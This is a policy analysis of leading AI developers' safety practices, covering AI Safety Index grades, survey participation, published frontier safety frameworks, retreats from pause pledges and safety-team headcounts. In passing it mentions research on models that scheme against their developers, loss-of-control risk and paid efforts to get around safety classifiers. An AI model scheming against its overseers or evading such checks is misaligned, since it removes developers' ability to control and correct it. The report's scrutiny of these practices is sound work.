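DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, all within a year. There is little sign that the company built a safety programme in the first five months or dismantled one in the next seven.

When the company's score rose, the Future of Life Institute credited it for helping to write standards and for employees who had become more outspoken about frontier risks. These improvements are real but small. Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 over the same months, while those of Anthropic, Meta and xAI hardly changed, so something the two Chinese companies had in common may have helped raise their scores. The December edition came with an explanation of China's regulatory system, and reviewers who read it may have been more willing to count compliance with Chinese rules as a safety practice.

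That explanation can't account for the later fall, because the Future of Life Institute kept it in the July 2026 edition, when DeepSeek's grades dropped in four domains. Risk Assessment and Governance both went from D to F, Current Harms from D+ to D-, and Information Sharing from C- to D-. The drop in Information Sharing is particularly odd, since according to the July evidence, DeepSeek's researchers and policy teams were engaging slightly more with existential risk than before. The company didn't answer the survey for either edition.

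Two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, may have lowered DeepSeek's Current Harms grade, because the US government alleges that the company supports the Chinese military. But a drop from D+ to D- in one domain lowers the overall score by only about a tenth of a point, and DeepSeek's overall score fell by 0.55.

Changes to the panel don't seem to be enough either. Two reviewers left after December and one joined. If every reviewer had graded every domain and the six who stayed hadn't changed their minds, the two who left would have had to give DeepSeek at least a C+ on average while those six gave it an F, which isn't very likely. Some of those who stayed probably judged similar evidence more harshly the second time.

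Reviewers had wide discretion in grading the lower-ranked companies because they were mostly grading an absence of evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. Both were right. Whether a company gets a D or an F for a lack of evidence depends on the reviewer's temperament, and the grade can easily change from one edition to the next.

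The pattern across all the developers fits this explanation. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the top three scores moved by an average of 0.04 and the other five by an average of 0.33. Some of that movement was real, particularly at Meta and xAI, but a gap of less than about half a point among the low scorers is weak evidence of a difference in safety. The gap between Musk's xAI and Mensch's Mistral is 0.32, so we can't tell from the Index which company does more about safety. Google DeepMind's 0.69 lead over Meta is more reliable, especially because the top three have led in every edition.

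### The developers that answered the survey

Five of the nine developers answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, and they received the five highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, since there are 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine. The same thing happened in December 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered and took the top five places out of eight. Under the same assumption, the chance of that would be 1 in 56.

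The companies that responded also changed between the two rounds. Meta began responding and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped responding and fell from fourth to seventh.

These coincidences are a little less impressive than they look, because a single reviewer could have changed who came fifth either time. Z.ai beat Meta to fifth place by 0.02 in December 2025 and Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 in July 2026. But even if Alibaba Cloud had come fifth in July, the respondents would have taken the top four places and sixth, and the probability of doing at least that well by chance is still only 1 in 63.

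The direct credit for taking part must be small. If the weights are even, raising one Information Sharing indicator from an F to an A+ adds 0.07 points to the overall score.

The evidence in the answers could matter more. Google DeepMind and Meta have not published whistleblower policies, but the Future of Life Institute learned something about their internal arrangements through the survey, and reviewers could then give the companies credit.

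Answering can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and it disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute then recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities and assess the risks of internal use before it begins. A company that stayed silent on both points avoided that criticism, though it may have received a worse grade as a result.

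Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud offer the closest thing to a controlled test of whether answering the survey raises a company's score. Both are Chinese, neither has published a safety framework, and neither has campaigned for limits on AI, whether its leaders have voiced concern or stayed silent. Z.ai answered the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't and scored 0.87. Z.ai also answered in December, yet its score has fallen by 0.24 points since then. If answering were worth half a point by itself, we would expect a larger difference between the two companies.

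The most likely explanation is that causation also runs the other way. Companies with policies and test programmes have something to report and staff whose job is to report it. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the December responses "a win for transparency", and they were, but companies that expected to look good had the most reason to respond. The Index therefore partly measures cooperation, which is itself partly a sign of the investment we want to measure. We can't fully separate the two without information from inside the companies that didn't respond.

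### Removing leaders' statements from the score

Besides the indicator on leaders' statements, three others in Information Sharing come close to measuring belief, or friendliness towards the Institute. They are the survey, whether anyone at the company endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and lobbying on AI regulation, which also determined whether a leader counted as offering costly support. With even weights, the four indicators make up a fifteenth of the overall grade, so they can account for at most 0.29 points of the difference between any two companies.

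A simple remedy is to drop the whole domain and average the remaining five letter grades. This also discards useful indicators, such as incident reporting, but nobody has to guess how reviewers weighted the ten indicators.

The Institute rounds its letter grades down, so averaging them gives too low a result. The published overall scores allow a more accurate average for the domains other than Information Sharing. A developer's overall score times six is the sum of its domain scores. Subtracting the range of scores covered by its Information Sharing letter, then dividing by five, gives a narrow range for the average of the other domains. For example, Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 gives a total of 5.28. Its D in Information Sharing means a score between 1.0 and 1.3, so its other five domains average between 0.80 and 0.86.

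| Developer | Published score | Other five domains, from letters | Other five domains, from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.40 | 2.45–2.53 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.98 | 2.14–2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.80 | 1.81–1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.78–0.84 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.52–0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.36–0.42 |
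| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.20–0.26 |

Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud change places when we use letter grades, and that has nothing to do with what their leaders have said. The swap comes from rounding, since Alibaba Cloud is already ahead if we average all six letters. In the more accurate version, their ranges overlap, so we can't say which is higher. The gap between developers with concerned leaders and those with dismissive ones shrinks from 0.87 to about 0.82.

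Leaders' beliefs could still affect grades in the other domains. In discussing Existential Safety, reviewers noted with approval that Meta had begun to engage with frontier risks, and the Institute criticised Mistral's leadership for playing them down. Both companies still got an F in that domain. Dropping it as well does not change the companies' order by letter grade, with Anthropic scoring 2.68, Meta 1.25 and Mistral still zero.

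Reviewers who have heard Amodei warn of catastrophe for years may read Anthropic's documents more generously than they would read the same text from Meta, and recalculating the grades cannot rule this out. The best evidence against a strong effect is that reviewers failed xAI even though they knew about Musk's warnings. They also remarked on the gap between those warnings and the company's actions.

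### The views of the people who grade

The Institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of its reviewers do too. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. The Institute chose reviewers partly because they had no conflicts of interest, but they may still not be neutral about whether catastrophe is likely.

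Someone who agrees with Mensch could object that using the Index to answer this report's question is circular. If people who fear catastrophe decide what counts as good practice, they will favour the practices of companies whose leaders share their fear. A company that spent its money on preventing fraud or making its models more accurate would get less credit, however much good that did.

This criticism has some merit, so a high score is better evidence that a company is preparing for catastrophe than that it is safe in general. That matters less here because the hypothesis is also about catastrophe. Many of the practices also now have support beyond one movement. The Institute's grading sheets match indicators to obligations in the EU Code of Practice and the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Legislators could also be wrong, but they answer to people who don't share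 the Institute's concerns.

The grades don't look like favoritism toward friends either. Reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards self-improving AI and risking an irreversible loss of control. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for preventing this "sensible but entirely inadequate".

### Mistral's objection

Mistral first appeared in the Index in July 2026 and ranked last. When the news agency AFP asked about the ranking, the company replied that the report's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The article notes that Mistral makes open models, while many of its competitors keep theirs closed.

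The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further (fine-tuning). A company that hosts its own model can refuse such requests or check the results, but Mistral can't supervise fine-tuning on someone else's computer. System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, also matter less when every user can write their own.

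Most of the indicators don't depend on keeping the weights secret. Mistral could test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and it has more reason to do so than competitors with closed models, because it can't withdraw the weights once they are released. It could also publish a whistleblower policy, answer the survey and write the safety framework it promised when it signed the Seoul commitments. Reviewers found that it performed poorly on safety benchmarks, which can be run on both open and closed models.

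The scores of other open developers weaken the objection. Z.ai publishes the weights of its flagship model and scored more than twice as high as Mistral. DeepSeek also publishes its flagship's weights but scored only slightly higher than Mistral, so openness may well lower the grade. We can't tell by how much from three companies that also differ in country and model strength.

### AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

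Agreement with independent scorecards would make the Index more convincing, but several obvious candidates aren't independent of it. AI Lab Watch, a website by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, compared what leading companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. He last updated it in September 2025, along with a companion site that examined the companies' claims about their models' safety.

The Institute uses his list of published safety research as evidence in the Existential Safety domain, adding later work and the companies he hadn't covered. It also takes its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings. If these scorecards agree with the Index, that may be because the reviewers used much the same evidence.

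Some other new scorecards test models instead of grading a company's policies or staff. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The Gray Swan benchmarks that iAfrica describes are another example.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a more useful comparison because it scores companies only on what they disclose, about risks and about other matters such as training data and computing power. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. It didn't include Z.ai.

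The same three companies rank highest, and Mistral and xAI are again near the bottom. For the eight developers in both, the rank correlation with the July 2026 AI Safety Index is 0.79, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. DeepSeek is the main exception, ranking fourth of the eight on transparency but seventh on safety. It seems to disclose much more about how it builds its models than about their risks.

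The correlation may be this high because companies that take safety seriously are more open, or because reviewers for the AI Safety Index have little other evidence and so reward openness. Both are probably true to some extent, and eight companies are too few to show which matters more.

IBM's score on the Transparency Index makes it harder to attribute openness to leaders' fear of AI. IBM is outside our sample of nine, but it scored 95, more than twice Anthropic's total. It sells AI mainly to large organisations, which have practical reasons to ask what a model was trained on. The developers with concerned leaders averaged 34 and those with dismissive leaders averaged 24.5, a much smaller difference than the gap between either group and IBM.

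## Published safety frameworks and what they cover

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. If leaders' fears affect their companies at all, they ought to affect these documents. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

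By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. Leaders' statements predict this split only loosely. Z.ai has no framework even though its chief executive is worried about the risk, and Meta's chief executive plays down the risk although the company has a framework. Home country predicts the split perfectly, since all five companies with frameworks are American or have an American parent and the other four are Chinese or French.

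### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow the same steps, from naming a type of risk to deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets a capability threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that might cause catastrophic damage.

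Next, the company has to find out whether a model has reached that point. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will settle this. It relies instead on Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which it presents its evidence and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes its testing more fully. It runs automated tests, has experts look more closely where needed, and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute reports that this group concluded that GPT-5's reasoning version had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold, so OpenAI needed adequate safeguards before it could release the model.

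For models past the weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from this screening, pays outsiders to find ways around it, and uses security measures to stop thieves from copying the models' weights.

In the last step, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether to approve releases and further development based on the risk assessment, and the chief executive has the final say on whether that assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the trust that elects most of the board's members must also approve.

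Testing is probably the weakest step, because a threshold does little good if nobody can tell when a model has passed it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

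Numerical thresholds in safety frameworks can still depend on uncertain estimates. Under the current version of its framework, Anthropic treats AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also treats research as automated if AI progress has doubled in speed, fitting two years of progress into one, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would then bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Although this definition is precise, applying it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

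### What the five frameworks cover

The tables describe the frameworks as they stood in June 2026, except for Anthropic's main policy, which it updated in July. Most of the details come from the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers.

| Developer | Framework | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
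| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Yes | Compliance framework only | Yes | Yes | Compliance framework only |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as a research topic | No |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lower-tier threshold | Exploratory threshold |
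| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Yes, but no test thresholds disclosed | Yes | Only as part of loss of control | Yes | No |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Yes | Yes, but no threshold | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | None published | – | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | None published | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | None published | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral | None published | – | – | – | – | – |

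| Developer | Numerical thresholds | Who can stop a release | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For the size of harm and for automated AI research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | About once a year, on whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | For the size of harm; partly for automated AI research | Company leadership; a board committee can reverse its decision | Of security controls only |
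| Google DeepMind | None | An unnamed "governance function" | None |
| Meta | Partly, for cyber and loss of control | Chief AI Officer | None |
| xAI | For the size of harm, biological and chemical risk, and loss of control | Not stated | None |

Surprisingly, Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, despite the hacking abilities of its Mythos system. Anthropic covers them only in a second document, which it wrote largely to satisfy regulators. It says it wants to reserve the main policy for the catastrophic risks it considers most important. That's a reasonable way to organise the documents, but it means legal obligations account for some of the coverage at the company with the most worried leader.

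The scale of harm covered differs widely by company. Anthropic's compliance document applies to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in California's law. xAI uses 100 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

None of these figures is a probability of disaster at which the company would stop. The Institute found no public plan from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta that puts a numerical limit on the chance of losing control of an AI system. Cumming reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Institute's panel, has asked companies to show that they can keep this risk below one in a hundred million a year. He took the figure from the standard for nuclear reactors. It may be far too strict for a technology with no accident statistics,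 but a company could choose and publish a laxer limit. Amodei has estimated the chance of catastrophe, but his company hasn't published the chance it would accept.

xAI has more numerical thresholds than Google DeepMind, and they seem to matter less. The company doesn't tie its thresholds for misuse and loss of control to any particular safeguard. It also argues that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. Musk's company has put figures in its framework and made designated risk owners responsible for reducing the risks, but it doesn't say who decides whether to release a model.

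Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, holds the power to approve releases, and he has warned about superintelligence in stronger terms than Zuckerberg. Meta's April 2026 framework also added loss of control as a full category of risk, even though Zuckerberg had called deception by AI systems a longer-term, theoretical worry. This fits the idea that leaders' beliefs matter, if Wang counts as the relevant leader.

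Meta's definitions are narrow, however, and cover only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, currently impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. They might exclude a model that made an existing route to a bioweapon much easier. One of the Institute's reviewers objected to this narrowing, and reviewers also thought Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate.

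Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, is specific about security but vague about who makes decisions. It links each major capability threshold to a level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, which ranks protections by how capable an attacker they can resist. For AI that could fully automate AI research, it recommends level 4 of 5, meant to hold off most operations by leading state hackers. Version 2.0 named the councils that might review a response plan, but version 3.1 refers only to the "appropriate governance function". The document therefore leaves Hassabis's own authority over a risky launch unclear.

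### Ratings of the frameworks

SaferAI, the nonprofit whose criteria the Institute borrows, rates how well developers identify, measure and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. It looks for paired thresholds, one measurement that would show a model had become dangerous and another that would show the safeguards were strong enough. Without the second, a company whose model crossed the first threshold could add a weak filter and claim to have complied.

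In its mid-2025 ratings, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

These scores are a poor guide to the 2026 documents, because every company in the group except OpenAI has since revised its framework, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. They are still useful for the question about belief. Meta scored just two points higher than Google DeepMind, and both frameworks were weak, so the scores don't suggest that Hassabis's concern had led to much firmer written commitments.

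The academic paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. It gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree. This makes it easier to check than the AI Safety Index, which keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential. But the paper's criteria follow earlier work by Campos and colleagues, so agreement with SaferAI would not be independent confirmation.

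The comparison uses standards from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Developers could object that those industries have decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, while no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. That makes exact probabilities hard to defend, but it doesn't justify a framework's failure to name the person who can stop a release, since doing so requires no accident data.

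### Who promised a framework and who published one

Seven of the nine developers signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and be open with the public about how they did this. In December 2024, the three Chinese developers signed separate industry commitments published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The EU Code of Practice opened for signature in the summer of 2025.

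| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | EU Code of Practice (2025) | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | No | Yes, through Google | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Refused | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Safety and security chapter only | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | No | No |
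| Alibaba Cloud | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Z.ai and Mistral are the two companies that signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. Z.ai's chief executive has called for a ban on superintelligence, while Mistral's is the clearest skeptic of catastrophic risk in the sample, so a shared view of that risk probably doesn't explain why neither company published.

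The Chinese commitments require less of companies. Signatories agree to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up teams to assess risks, define realistic safety baselines and prevent the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". They don't have to publish their own frameworks, so DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud haven't broken a promise by not doing so. One Future of Life Institute reviewer dismissed the commitments signed by companies without published frameworks as "generic". Reviewers still graded Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly above DeepSeek, crediting them for their dedicated safety teams.

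Mistral's case is harder to judge. A company that signs the EU Code must write a framework for its most powerful models and report on their safety to the EU's AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral may therefore have a framework that regulators can read but the Institute's reviewers can't. If so, its F overstates the gap between Mistral and the American companies, whose frameworks are public, as California now requires.

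But a private framework wouldn't satisfy the Seoul commitments, which call for public transparency except where disclosure would reveal sensitive commercial information or increase risk. And if Mistral had a good framework, it could easily have said so when journalists asked about its grade. Instead it told Axios that businesses using its open models can build in the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone.

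Meta's framework is evidence that releasing open weights doesn't excuse a company from making safety commitments. When Meta plans to release weights, it commits to testing its safeguards against attackers who retrain the model to remove them. These tests might lead Meta to conclude that some models are too dangerous to release openly. Mistral could adopt the same test, though it would have more to lose from that conclusion because open models are central to its business.

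Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal danger. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The lapses were small, and we know about them only because Anthropic reported them. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute described a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual safety practices across the industry.

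### Publishers outside the nine

The nine developers are a small sample, and other companies have published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, lists twelve companies with published frameworks. They are the five already discussed and Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

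These companies are evidence against the idea that publishing a framework requires a worried leader. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Aidan Gomez of Cohere have both played down catastrophic risk in public, yet both their companies have frameworks. Whether a company is American also doesn't fully explain the divide among the nine. Naver and G42 are foreign companies with far less powerful models than OpenAI's, and both have published frameworks.

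All twelve companies signed the Seoul commitments, some after the summit. A public promise seems to have been enough to get most companies to publish a framework, whatever their leaders thought about extinction risk.

The publication dates fit the hypothesis better. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and all three had leaders who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Google DeepMind published only days before the summit, when it presumably knew what companies were about to promise. The three companies were also the leading developers at the time, so they had the most to write about. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks in 2023, before governments had secured a general promise from companies to write them. Leaders' beliefs may therefore have influenced the first frameworks more than their later adoption by other companies.

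### How the pause pledges weakened

The most demanding promise in any safety framework is to stop development. A developer that stops can lose its lead, so this is the promise we would most expect a leader who fears catastrophe to defend. Four of the five companies that have published frameworks have weakened it.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now says it will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so the commitment no longer applies if a competitor is close behind. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

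OpenAI has kept more of its original pledge. Its 2025 framework still commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches the framework's highest threshold, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, show that it doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

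OpenAI also changed its release rule, which had allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. It can now release a model with "High" capabilities if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Both rules take safeguards into account, so this is a smaller retreat than it looks. The main difference is that OpenAI now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient instead of scoring the remaining risk.

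Google DeepMind weakened and then dropped its pledge to pause over several versions of its safety framework. In version 1.0, the company wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if its safeguards weren't ready. In version 2.0, it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no commitment to pause. The company has dropped its check on development, but still says it will release a model to the public only after deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

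Meta made its change in a single revision. Its 2025 framework used the instruction "Stop" for models at the "Critical" threshold and "Do not release" for those at the "High" threshold. The April 2026 version replaced these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The change may partly reflect Meta's move to a closed flagship model. When the alternative is publishing a model's weights, holding it back is often the only reliable safeguard, but a company can put filters around a model on its own servers. That could explain the new rule for release, but not why Meta dropped the instruction to stop development.

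xAI had less to retreat from. It says it may shut systems down temporarily if the risk warrants it, but it doesn't tie that to a threshold.

Anthropic has given the longest explanation of its decision. In its current policy, it argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't yet arisen. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider it was responding to increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Hassabis has expressed a similar concern that no company can slow down alone.

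The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little for the world if its competitors build the same thing a few months later. But it assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the outcome safer, which is convenient for Anthropic to believe, and every other developer can make the same argument. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers worried that if each company excuses itself from strict rules when its competitors don't follow them, all of them can end up with weak rules.

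These conditions are also hard to reconcile with the companies' promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The text of that promise makes no exception for cases where a competitor is catching up.

Anthropic's policy shows the size of the retreat unusually clearly because it lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, the company recommends that developers have roughly RAND level 4 security. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model. It says it can't commit to following the stricter list unilaterally, but it has promised to do so where it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

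Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he credits the company for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking its promise later. If Anthropic would never have paused while its competitors caught up, the new text describes the company more accurately than the old one did. The revision would then be stronger evidence that the original pledge had been worth little than that safety investment has fallen.

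A company may also be more cautious than its written pledge requires and hold back a model that its framework would have let it release. Although Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all warned of catastrophe, their companies weakened their written commitments under competitive pressure, as Meta did. For more than a year before April 2026, Meta had a firmer written rule about when to stop than Google DeepMind did.

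## Safety staff, budgets and published research

A few people can write a safety framework in a few months. Carrying it out takes researchers, engineers and chips that a company could otherwise use to improve its products, so safety spending should be better evidence of what its leaders believe than the framework is. But companies disclose much less about this spending than about their policies.

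### What companies disclose when asked

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to name their technical safety teams and say what each team did and roughly how many full-time researchers and engineers it had. The question covered work such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing for dangerous capabilities. Companies had to count each person only once and separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

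Only Z.ai gave a headcount, reporting "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on product safety, for example by stopping users from tricking the model into breaking its rules. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including one on models that scheme against their developers. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and a red team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security.

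Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank. The company probably chose not to answer, because its answer also seems to be missing from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 survey. The blank could also be a clerical error, since elsewhere in the same table an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model appears under OpenAI's name.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) as having answered the first survey in this series, in July 2025. They ranked second, fourth and sixth out of seven in that edition, so the close match between answering and scoring well only appeared later.

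The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes answers about safety staffing from xAI, Zhipu and OpenAI. xAI reported three safety engineers who did both research and product work, and one person who worked only on product safety. This is the most precise headcount in any of the three surveys. xAI didn't repeat it, and although it answered the December survey, it seems to have skipped this question. Zhipu called its staffing confidential. OpenAI mentioned several teams without giving a headcount, as it has done in every round since.

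Z.ai's safety staff count fell from "20~30" in December 2025 to "10+" in 2026, but the company may not have cut anyone. The December figure covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, while the 2026 figure covers only the Safety Center. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after its main training. Much of that work makes a model more useful as well as safer, so the December figure probably included people whose main job was improving the product.

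Nobody checks these answers either. In both 2025 surveys, Z.ai said it had published a safety framework and was implementing it, but in 2026 it said it had not published one.

### Outside estimates of headcount

The main American laboratories declined to give Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, their safety staff numbers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) therefore uses an estimate from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm.

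Glass.ai made the estimate by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, according to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* It found 373 such people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. It estimated that the four companies together had more than 11,000 employees.

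Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, counting people who keep AI systems secure or try to prevent chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are often outsiders paid for each flaw they find. But it must have missed employees whose online profiles don't describe their work.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered better figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The estimate may well be too low, but only Anthropic can show by how much.

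*Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, puts OpenAI at about 200. That would leave roughly 50 for Google DeepMind, since xAI had only a handful. The split is second-hand, so it is less reliable than the total.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has much lower numbers because it is meant to count only technical safety researchers. Its September 2025 estimates were 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 5 at Meta and 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

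These numbers are rough too. The post's author used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites and, in some cases, from their research agendas and publications. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

Press reporting supports xAI's own low figure. According to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, two people with knowledge of the matter said the company's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams, which work to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. A former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI, as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety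 concerns*.

| Developer | Safety staff | Date | Who is included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | September 2025 | Technical safety researchers | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
| Anthropic | 119 | March 2026 | Broad range of safety roles | Mint |
| OpenAI | 15 | September 2025 | Technical safety researchers | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
| OpenAI | About 200 | March 2026 | Broad range of safety roles; second-hand figure | Mentat |
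| Google DeepMind | 30 | September 2025 | Technical safety researchers | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
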